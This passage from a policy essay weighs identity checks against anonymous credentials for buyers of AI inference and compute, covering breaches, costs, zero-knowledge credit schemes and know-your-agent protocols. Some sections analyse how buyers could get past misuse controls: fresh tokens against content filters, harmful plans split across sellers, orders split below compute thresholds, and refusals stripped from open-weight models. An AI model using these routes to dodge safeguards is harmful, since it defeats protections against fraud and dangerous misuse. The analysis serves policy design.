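Other figures are less certain. Crowdfund Insider attributes 204 million exposed American records to the verification company IDMerit, but the company disputes this, according to Biometric Update's *IDMerit disputes report of 1B records exposed in unsecured ID verification database*. Paganini's article summarises a count of 88 breaches of identity checks since 2011, 37 of them since January 2024. A VPN company, which has an interest in alarming readers, compiled the count, and it doesn't show how many companies kept their documents safe.

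The risk grows with the number of companies that hold copies of a person's identity documents. If each company had a 1 per cent chance of a breach in a given year, someone who had shown a passport to ten of them would have about a 10 per cent chance of having a copy exposed that year. After a breach, victims cannot change their faces as they would a password.

These thefts also weaken the checks, because a criminal who needs a genuine-looking licence to open an AI account can buy a stolen scan. Asking customers for a live video may prevent this, but it gives the AI provider another sensitive record to protect.

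### People who can't pass

The World Bank estimates that roughly 800 million people have no official proof of identity. Others have documents that a particular seller doesn't accept, or documents that show different names.

Under the 2024 US proposal to identify foreign cloud customers, Americans would have had to show that they weren't foreign. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, pointed out that a driving licence can't prove this, because foreign visitors can get one (CDT 2024). That leaves a passport, a green card or possibly a birth certificate. Roughly half of Americans have no valid passport, and a birth certificate has no photograph to compare with the person presenting it.

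Identity checks also reject some honest customers by mistake. At an error rate of 1 per cent, a seller with 100 million honest customers would turn away a million of them. Some would pass on a second attempt, but others would give up or buy from a seller that doesn't check.

Identity checks can cause long delays for companies. *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), from a trade group of mostly small and medium-sized hosting companies, cites a survey in which banks took 31 to 210 days to complete a customer review, at a cost of $500 to $4,500. These figures probably reflect corporate customers with complicated ownership, and are a poor guide to how long it takes to check one person's passport. But a start-up renting a cluster of chips might face that kind of review.

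### Who can afford to check

The Department of Commerce (2024) expected each check under its proposal to take about 20 minutes of a manager's time and cost $39. It assumed that between 25 and 1,837 firms would each have 100 to 1,000 relevant new accounts a year, and estimated the total cost at no more than $171.7 million a year.

i2Coalition considered this far too low, because firms would have to check Americans too. One of its members estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than a million dollars to set up a system. A company with 1,000 new customers a year would then spend 1,000 dollars on each in the first year. One with ten million would spend ten cents. The estimate comes from a company that opposed the rule, and a small seller could reduce its costs by hiring a verification firm. But the fixed costs clearly favour large sellers, and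 Commerce believed that four companies already dominated the market.

CCIA (2024), a trade association whose members include major cloud companies, warned that if providers had to identify each recipient, they might stop giving small businesses and charities free protection against cyberattacks.

### Objections to the cloud proposal

CDT supported the aim of stopping foreign hackers but objected to keeping data on every foreign customer for two years after an account closed, because few of them posed any threat. It predicted that providers would also keep copies of Americans' documents in case auditors asked for proof of the checks. It wanted the rule to require providers to destroy those copies promptly.

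CDT also argued that the separate reports on AI training would violate the Stored Communications Act. The Act generally requires the government to get a subpoena, court order or warrant before a cloud company hands over a customer's details, but the proposal would have made companies send them automatically. CDT accepted that the record-keeping duty didn't raise the same legal problem.

The Global Network Initiative (GNI, 2024) warned that large stores of customer data would attract government demands as well as hackers. CCIA thought that some other governments might copy the rule to find dissidents, journalists and human-rights workers. A dissident who rents a server abroad may be safe from her own police only because the company doesn't know who she is.

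Critics also doubted that the checks would work. A presidential advisory committee concluded in 2023 that identifying foreign customers was unlikely to reduce abuse, and warned that criminals would buy more stolen identities. i2Coalition acknowledged in its comments that the committee hadn't seen rigorous studies comparing approaches. The security think tank IST (2024) expected checks to be a "mere inconvenience" to sophisticated state hackers and preferred programmes in which providers cooperate to detect abuse.

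Commerce answered that the authorities struggle to trace and stop attacks if they can't establish who is behind them. It admitted that it lacked the data to put a value on the benefits. Neither side, then, had measured how many attacks the checks would prevent.

### Discrimination without evidence

These objections leave out a social benefit of anonymous buying. In *Private Again*, Mukherjee and Chang argue that it could prevent sellers from discriminating. A shop needs data about its customers to charge more in certain postcodes or steer members of some groups toward worse products. If an agent buys for customers and reveals nothing about them, the shop has to treat them all alike.

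But American discrimination law relies on the same data. A buyer claiming disparate treatment has to show that the seller treated her worse than a similar person from another group. A buyer claiming disparate impact has to show that an apparently neutral practice hurts one group more, which requires knowing who the customers are. If the customers are all anonymous agents, the seller has no records that could support either claim.

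Many such cases would fail before trial. American courts dismiss a complaint unless it contains facts that make the accusation plausible. The buyer can't get the seller's records until her complaint passes this test, and she may need those records to pass it. Programmes that favour disadvantaged groups, such as contracts reserved for minority-owned businesses, would also stop working if bidders were anonymous.

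Mukherjee and Chang expect wealthy and technically skilled people to get the best agents first. Sellers could then concentrate their discrimination on people who remained visible to them. Governments might subsidise private agents, as they subsidise telephone service and legal aid, and sellers might ban agents. Mukherjee and Chang compare such bans to the pass laws that made free Black Americans carry papers before the Civil War. Authorities have used identification to exclude people, but a shop's refusal to serve software is far less severe than a law under which people without papers could be jailed or sold.

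The argument is weaker for AI inference than for books. A customer's dialect, spelling or questions can suggest her race, age or income even if her payment reveals nothing, so a model might give her worse answers. But outsiders could detect this without knowing any customer's name, by sending pairs of prompts that differ only in dialect and comparing the answers. Such tests could show that the model discriminates, though they wouldn't prove that it harmed a particular customer.

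### The case for asking for names

A man who loses his savings to a fraudulent letter can't sue or get a court to order repayment unless someone identifies the fraudster, who can otherwise carry on. If the police can match the letter to an AI account, a seller that checks its customers' identities can give them a suspect. Without those checks, the seller can supply only the text, the time and perhaps a network address.

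Mukherjee and Chang suggest two ways to help victims without identifying every buyer to the seller. Agent providers could keep records and release them only when a judge authorises it, and insurance could compensate people defrauded by anonymous buyers. Insurance might repay the man's savings, but it wouldn't stop the next letter or adequately make up for an attack that kills people.

Supporters of identification can accept that nearly all customers are harmless. They worry that one customer in millions might do enormous damage, which would make the usual experience of selling to strangers a poor guide to the risk. Identification might also prevent harm without leaving any record of having done so. A teenager curious about writing malware may decide against it if the account is in his name. Deterrence is likely to be weaker for professional criminals, who can use stolen documents.

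Anonymity may even leave honest users with less privacy and freedom, because a seller that can't exclude a dangerous person has more reason to inspect every request closely and refuse anything doubtful. By contrast, OpenAI's cybersecurity programme gives people who verify their identity access to capabilities that it withholds from others, so a security researcher may gain more by identifying herself than she loses.

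### Comparing purchases of different sizes

Whether a check is proportionate depends on what it costs, how many people it affects and how much harm it prevents. Let c be the cost of checking one customer, N the number of customers checked for each one who would otherwise cause serious harm, and p the share of those offenders whom the check stops. The check is worthwhile if the average harm, H, is large enough:

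H > c × N ÷ p

Nobody knows the true values for AI, but made-up ones can illustrate how much depends on the size of the purchase. Suppose that one in a million buyers of inference would cause serious harm, and that checking every buyer, at $39 each, would stop a tenth of these offenders. Checking everyone would then be justified only if the average offender would cause more than $390 million in harm. An automated check might cost only $2, which would lower the threshold to $20 million. If customers also valued their privacy at $10 each, the threshold would rise to $120 million.

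Suppose that one in 100 customers for large clusters is dangerous, a thorough review costs 4,500 dollars, and reviews stop half of the dangerous customers. Reviews are then worth their cost if each dangerous customer they stop would have caused more than 900,000 dollars of harm on average, which is less than a month's rent for 760 H100s.

The table uses the earlier prices of five dollars per million tokens and 2.50 dollars per chip-hour.

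| Purchase | What it could enable | Whom a duty to identify would affect | A $39 check compared with the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 of inference | About 400 short fraudulent letters, or one dangerous answer, if the model doesn't refuse | Potentially hundreds of millions of people | 39 times |
| Eight H100s for a day, $480 | Running an open-weight model after removing its refusals | Researchers, students, hobbyists and small businesses | 8 per cent |
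| 760 H100s for 30 days, about $1.37 million | Training a substantial model, or running many copies of one, with no developer watching | Mostly companies, and relatively few of them | 0.003 per cent |

Identifying who rents a large cluster also reveals less about individuals. The seller learns which company is renting the chips and who owns it, but not, for example, what a patient asked about her illness. Most of these customers already sign contracts in their own names, so they have little anonymity to lose.

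The single server is a harder case. A student can afford to rent one, but no model developer can refuse the user's requests or notice misuse. A duty to identify customers who rent one would affect many honest people, though far fewer than a duty covering all inference.

The price of inference is a poor measure of its danger. One customer could spend thousands of dollars translating novels, while another could spend a cent on one answer about a weapon. The model's capabilities matter more. If a company limits checks to models or features that could help cause exceptional harm, as OpenAI does with its cybersecurity models, the checks affect fewer people and target more serious harm. Those people include security researchers, whose prompts may describe weaknesses that their clients haven't yet fixed, so a leak of those prompts could itself cause serious harm.

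## Can a buyer prove enough without giving a name?

An AI company that asks to see a customer's passport learns her name, nationality and date of birth. It may need to know only that somebody reliable has checked who she is, that she isn't on a sanctions list, and that she hasn't exceeded a usage limit. An anonymous credential lets her prove cryptographically that she meets conditions like these, without revealing who she is.

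### Three facts and no name

Suppose the woman with questions about her illness visits an approved body, such as a bank. The bank checks her passport and the sanctions list, then signs a credential that her phone stores. The credential contains a secret number held only on her phone, the date of the sanctions check, and a balance of credits that limits how much she can use.

When she sends a question to an AI company, her phone keeps the credential and sends a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows a statement is true without revealing the numbers behind it. The proof shows that she holds a credential signed by the bank, that the sanctions check took place in the past month, and that she has enough credits left. The company learns nothing else from it. Even if the company and the bank compared records, they couldn't tell which of the bank's customers had asked the question, unless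 very few customers held credentials.

Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) describes a simple design for credits in which a buyer shows a counter and the server reduces it after each request. But the server could give her an unusual value and recognise her when she returned with it. Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT), a draft internet standard, hide the counter from the server. Suppose she has 12 credits and a question costs 5. Her phone proves that the 7 she will have left fits in ten binary digits, without revealing those digits. If the question cost 13, she would have −1 left. The arithmetic in these schemes wraps around like a clock, so −1 becomes an enormous number that doesn't fit in ten binary digits, and the proof fails. After a valid proof, the company signs a new credential for a balance it can't see, and records the old credential's serial number so that nobody can reuse that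 credential.

The proof is only as reliable as the check behind it. If the government adds her name to the sanctions list tomorrow, her credential will still work until the end of the month. She could also let somebody else use her phone. The limit applies to each credential, so someone who got credentials from three banks would have three times the credits, unless the banks compared lists of the people they had served.

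A bank and an AI company would also have trouble using ACT together, because checking a credential requires the same secret key as issuing it. This works for Cloudflare when it issues credentials for websites behind its own network. But a bank would have to give its key to every AI company that accepted its credentials, and any of those companies could then issue credentials to people nobody had checked. Versions that anyone can check with a public key are possible, but they take more computing time.

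Companies that check identities have begun to use this idea to prove simpler facts. Persona's *Double-Blind Verification* (2026) describes a system for proving age that separates the identity check from the later, anonymous use of the result. Persona can count and bill for each use but says it can't connect that use to the business that obtained the credential. Age is an easy case because proof that someone is over 18 doesn't go out of date.

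### Credits with a deposit at stake

*ZK API Usage Credits*, a proposal by Davide Crapis and Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin for private AI credits on that blockchain, replaces the bank's identity check with a deposit. A user stays anonymous as long as she follows the rules and can lose the deposit if she doesn't. Suppose she deposits $10 and each question costs at most 5 cents.

1. Her software picks a secret number, k, and sends its hash to a smart contract with the $10. The contract adds the hash to a public list of depositors.
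2. Each question uses a numbered ticket, starting from zero. Her software proves that the hash of its secret is on the list, without revealing which entry it is, and that she can afford the ticket:

   (i + 1) × C ≤ D + R

Here i is the ticket's number, C the maximum cost of a question, D her deposit and R the total of her refunds so far.
3. Her software sends the proof with a code that is unique to the ticket but doesn't show whose ticket it is. The server looks the code up in its list of spent tickets.
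4. The server answers the question. If the answer cost only 1 cent, the server signs a refund for the other 4 cents, which her software stores for later proofs.

Without refunds, her deposit would cover 200 questions. With refunds, it covers 996 if each question costs a cent, and the remaining 4 cents are less than the maximum price of another. The deposit also limits her speed, because she can have at most 200 questions waiting for refunds at once.

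To stop her from using a ticket twice, each request includes a point on a secret line:

y = k + a × x

The server sees x, which is a hash of the buyer's question, and y, which equals k + ax. Here k is her secret, and the slope a depends on k and the ticket's number. The server needs two points to find the line, and it gets them if she uses the same ticket for two different questions. Suppose k is 7 and a is 3. A question with the hash 2 gives a y of 13, and a second question with the hash 5 gives 22. The server divides the difference of 9 by the difference between the hashes, which is 3, to find the slope. It then calculates her secret as 13 − 3 × 2 = 7. Anyone who has the secret can take her deposit. The coins that Chaum, Fiat and Naor designed in 1990 exposed a cheat's account number in a similar way, but this scheme has no accounts.

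This penalises a user who cheats on payment, but not one who pays for every question and asks how to build a weapon. Crapis and Buterin therefore add a separate policy stake. If a request breaks the provider's rules, the provider can have the contract destroy the stake but can't keep the money, so it has no financial reason to accuse honest users. The blockchain records each destroyed stake with the ticket's code and any evidence the provider attaches, so outsiders can see how often a provider destroys stakes.

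The proposal doesn't explain how the contract would find the right stake from a code designed not to identify its user. One solution might be to let users withdraw a stake only if they prove that none of their tickets is on the list of violations.

The right size for the stake is also hard to choose. Suppose it is $100 and the provider's filter wrongly flags one in 100,000 harmless questions. A person who asks 1,000 harmless questions a year has about a 1 per cent chance of losing her stake that year, and might have to identify herself to appeal. A fraudster who expects to make thousands of dollars can put down another $100 and carry on, so the stake makes detected misuse more expensive but doesn't exclude anyone who can pay.

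### What the critics found

Contributors to the discussion of *ZK API Usage Credits* pointed out that the deposit is public. If a buyer deposits USDC from an address that an exchange can connect to her, and a new anonymous user starts asking questions a few minutes later, the timing suggests that she is that user. Circle could also freeze the USDC in the contract, which would affect every depositor.

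Users could also cheat by penalising themselves. If a provider collected its money after every ten questions, a user could deliberately reuse a ticket and claim her own deposit before the provider collected, leaving it unpaid for as many as nine questions. One contributor suggested locking a forfeited deposit for a while so that the provider could claim what it was owed.

Providers could also cheat by overstating what an answer cost and refunding too little. An engineer formerly at the AI company Hugging Face proposed flat prices for answers of up to 256, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, with no refunds. This would also make requests in the same class look alike to the billing system. He estimated that users would pay 20 to 40 per cent extra for length they didn't use. Another contributor thought the excess would be closer to a hundredfold, because some questions make a model work far longer than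 others and nobody knows in advance which ones.

Some critics doubted that anybody needed the system. One argued that people who want privacy will run models on their own machines. A supporter replied that the hardware for a leading model cost around $50,000. Another critic thought KYC and AML rules would prevent OpenAI from adopting the system. That overstates the obstacle, since no general American rule requires OpenAI to identify its customers.

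The most serious objection is that people's questions identify them even if they don't give a name. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested this with real conversations in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* They imagined a provider that had known its users by name until they all switched to an anonymous service. They treated the most recent quarter of the conversations as anonymous, converted every conversation into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and looked for each anonymous conversation's closest match among the earlier, named ones.

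The provider could correctly match at least one conversation for 50 to 75 per cent of the programmers it already knew, and for up to about 10 per cent of people who used a general chatbot. Short programming requests therefore offer less protection than one might expect. But the test included only about 30 known programmers, and people who keep working on the same project are probably easy to match. Software that rewrote the prompts to hide names and writing style made almost no difference.

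These matches would be poor evidence on their own. Pham and colleagues allowed the provider to wrongly match up to 10 per cent of the users it didn't know. If an anonymous service had 1,000 chatbot users and the provider knew 100 of them, it would correctly match about 10 of those and wrongly match up to 90 of the others. That might be accurate enough for advertising, but police looking for a suspect should be concerned about the false matches.

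Defenders of the credits accept that the content of requests can reveal who someone is, but treat this as a separate problem from payment. One argued in the discussion thread that even if content and timing linked 80 per cent of a person's requests, the other 20 per cent might concern something unrelated and stay anonymous.

The Ethereum Foundation has since put the design into practice in zkAPI, which it launched with the Open Anonymity Project on 1 October 2026, according to *Ethereum Foundation launches zkAPI to let users pay for AI models* (Abrams, 2026). A user's software proves that a deposit backs her request, and a server gives her a temporary API key with a spending cap. She uses the key to send questions directly to the AI company, and the server deducts the cost from her private balance when the key expires. This needs one proof per key instead of one per question, but the AI company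 can presumably link all the questions she sends with the same key. The rewriting tools that Pham and colleagues tested included one from the Open Anonymity Project, so zkAPI's users shouldn't rely on that tool to disguise them.

### Privacy Pass and PrivateX402

Privacy Pass is older and much more widely used. Like ecash, it relies on blind signatures, but its tokens represent permission instead of money. In a version for AI agents, a user logs in to the company that runs her agent, and the company allows her, for example, 100 tokens an hour. An issuer signs the tokens without seeing them, and her agent uses up one with each request to a website.

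Apple uses these tokens to spare iPhone users some of the puzzles websites use to block bots, and Cloudflare uses them in its own bot checks. The paid search engine Kagi accepts them from subscribers who don't want it to link their searches to their accounts. Chainbound's *Private API Credits* proposes a similar arrangement for prepaid access to software services, which would be simpler than the Ethereum design. Limiting how much each user can do is less mature, and Cloudflare's *Privacy Pass* describes production uses of it as still in development.

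The issuer can't revoke an ordinary Privacy Pass token, which is a serious weakness in a control on misuse. If a user's first request of the hour is an attack, the website can block that request, but she can still send 99 more. Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC), another draft standard, uses one credential for many requests but has the same weakness. With ACT, the website has to sign a new credential after every request, so it can shut a user out by refusing to sign, or deduct extra credits when a request looks suspicious. This also means a user must wait for one request to finish before she sends the next.

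Even this exclusion may not last. In the bank example, the AI company could refuse to renew the woman's credential after a harmful question, but the bank wouldn't know whose credential it was and would issue her another when the month was over. The IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), a draft standard for agents, acknowledges that controls that depend on knowing who misbehaved don't work with anonymous users. The draft supports rate limits, but not lists of banned users or audits of what a particular agent has done.

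PrivateX402, a design from the Ethereum software company Nethermind, solves a different problem. If a person paid several specialised agents for one task, her payments would show outsiders what the task was. In McMenamin and Grigor's example in *PrivateX402*, someone who spends 80 per cent of a budget on a medical research agent and 20 per cent on a pharmacy agent is probably ill.

The user makes a single public deposit and commits to a hidden list of agents, with a maximum for each. She then pays them with signed receipts that stay off the blockchain. At the end, she settles with all of them in one transaction that hides each agent's share. She also deposits an additional half of the budget as collateral, so a $10 budget requires $15. If she understates what she owes, an agent can produce its receipt within a day, and the contract then destroys her collateral.

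PrivateX402 hides spending from the public but proves only that the buyer can pay. Her payments to each agent are still visible to that agent, and anyone can see the address that made the deposit. PrivateX402 is still a prototype, while Privacy Pass runs on a very large number of phones and zkAPI is open to the public.

### Know your agent

Some payment and technology companies want agents to carry more identification. Their schemes, often called "know your agent", link an agent to the person or firm responsible for it and state its spending powers.

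Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, relies on mandates, which are signed statements of what a user has approved. A user who is present at the checkout approves the exact basket and price. Otherwise, she signs her conditions beforehand, such as a limit of $50 on inference this month. If the agent buys something she didn't approve, the bank and the seller can compare the purchase with the mandate to decide who should bear the loss.

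Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced a month later, helps a shop tell an approved shopping agent from a hostile bot. The agent signs each web request with its own key, and the shop looks up the matching public key in a directory. The signature is valid only at that shop and for a few minutes, and it shows whether the agent is browsing or paying.

Cloudflare supports a similar signature system, Web Bot Auth, that shows websites which company operates an agent. Cloudflare opposes extending it to the agent's users, because websites could then track them. An agent built with Cloudflare's software can also pay from an x402 wallet, but a wallet's signature proves only that the agent controls the money at an address.

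A user can also set limits in her own software. In *AESP* (Wang, 2026), the user's master key certifies each of her agents, and a program checks every payment against eight rules, including a limit per transaction, a list of permitted recipients and a total budget. The program sends any payment outside the rules to her phone for approval. The rules work only if the agent can't reach the signing key by another route. Wang's target is to block at least 90 per cent of unauthorised payments while holding up no more than 5 per cent of legitimate ones.

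| Scheme | What it attests | Who vouches | How authority ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AP2 | What the user allowed the agent to buy | The user, by signing; the company that holds her payment details | The mandate expires, or the payment company blocks the card or account |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | That Visa has approved the agent, and what it is doing on the site | Visa | Visa removes the agent's key from the directory |
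| Cloudflare's Web Bot Auth | Which company operates the agent | The operator, through its published key | The operator withdraws the key, or websites stop trusting it |
| x402 wallet on Cloudflare | That the agent controls an address | Nobody | The owner stops funding the wallet or moves the money |
| AESP | That a particular owner certified the agent and set its limits | The owner | The owner freezes the agent |

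All these schemes depend on agents identifying themselves voluntarily. An honest shopping agent has good reason to do so, because shops might otherwise block it. An agent whose owner wants to stay hidden can pay a Routstr node with an ecash token, and the node doesn't require a mandate or a signature. Know-your-agent schemes can prevent this only where sellers refuse agents without credentials, and those sellers also need a way to recognise an agent that poses as a person.

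An agent may still have valid credentials after its owner loses control of it. If the owner signed a mandate for $50 a month and then died, the agent could keep buying inference until the mandate expired or somebody cancelled it. Short mandates reduce this risk, but owners have to renew them more often.

Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and Shopify are developing Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), a compromise between naming an agent's owner and knowing nothing about her. TechSpot reports that websites with good evidence that a user is a real person would issue her tokens, which her agent could show to other websites to prove that it acts for a human, without revealing which one. The companies have not announced a deployment date, according to The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge*.

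### Watching the requests

A seller can also control misuse without any credential by filtering out harmful requests, as OpenAI does. A filter can stop even a single dangerous question.

Names still make a filter more effective, because a seller that catches a named customer can ban her. If a filter catches half of all harmful requests, a customer who is banned the first time she is caught has a 50 per cent chance of getting her request answered. If she can return with a new token each time, the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.5^4, or about 94 per cent. This exaggerates the effect, since a filter that refuses a request once will probably refuse it again. Sellers with better filters have less need for names. If the filter catches 99 per cent of harmful requests, the chance that at least one of four independent attempts succeeds is only about 4 per cent.

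Filters are worse at catching a plan split into harmless-looking questions, especially if the buyer spends a different token on each. The seller could try to group anonymous conversations by author. When Pham and colleagues did this, their groups scored between 0.4 and 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect and random grouping scored 0.1 to 0.3. That might be enough to reveal some suspicious patterns. But the seller would have to group everyone's conversations to find them, and would learn which questions about illness, debt or politics came from the same honest person.

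If a buyer splits questions among several sellers, no seller can see the whole plan unless the sellers share what customers ask. Sharing would expose honest users to more companies than an identity check at one seller would. Filters also don't cover open-weight models that buyers run themselves.

### Limits on speed and volume

A seller can limit the number of requests without reading them. This is most useful against misuse that takes many requests, such as mass fraud or distillation, but it does nothing to prevent a single dangerous answer.

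A buyer can easily get around a limit on each token by using several tokens. If a seller allows 100 requests a day per token, ten tokens allow 1,000. Limits on accounts have the same problem when accounts are easy to create. With a limit of 100 requests a day per account, the proxy network that Anthropic found running 20,000 fraudulent accounts could have sent two million requests a day.

Sellers can make splitting harder by tying the limit to something people can't easily get more of. If a bank issued each person only one anonymous credential, that person could ask one seller only 100 questions, however many tokens she spent. A deposit has a similar effect without an identity check. If every user had to deposit $100, someone posing as 1,000 users would have to tie up $100,000. That would deter a small fraudster more than a well-funded laboratory, and would also exclude honest people who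 can't spare $100.

Splitting purchases among sellers is harder to prevent. An ARC credential with a limit of 100 allows 100 requests at every website that accepts it, so a buyer could make 500 requests across five sellers. The sellers could enforce one total if they shared a list of used credentials, or if the buyer spent from a single hidden balance under ACT. Both methods require sellers to cooperate, and the limit would not apply at a seller that didn't take part.

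A limit enforced through an anonymous credential reveals almost nothing about honest users. Websites' current methods reveal more, because they recognise people by network address and device details. They can also shut out innocent users, because a website that blocks the source of an attack may block thousands of other agents running the same software in the same data centre.

### Names only for large orders

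A compute threshold, like the one Egan and Heim proposed, would let honest users below it stay anonymous. Those above it are mostly companies that sign contracts anyway.

A buyer can evade a badly drawn threshold by splitting an order. Suppose sellers must identify anyone who rents more than eight H100s at once. A buyer who wanted 760 could place 95 separate orders for eight, each with a different token. A single seller might notice that 95 new customers had arrived together and were exchanging data, but if the buyer used 95 sellers, each would see only one small order.

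Spreading servers across data centres would slow down training, because chips that train a model together have to exchange results constantly and the connections between data centres are far slower than those inside one. Copies of a finished model work independently, so 95 scattered servers can run as many as 95 in the same building. A threshold therefore controls training better than it controls inference.

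A buyer can also split an order over time. Eight chips for 95 days provide as many chip-hours as 760 chips for one day:

8 × 24 × 95 = 760 × 24 = 18,240

A limit on the total would cover this, but the seller would have to know that today's customer was the same one who came last month. A named account would show that, and so would an anonymous credential with a hidden balance of chip-hours. With the credential, the customer could prove each time that she was still below the threshold, and would have to give her name only if the proof failed.
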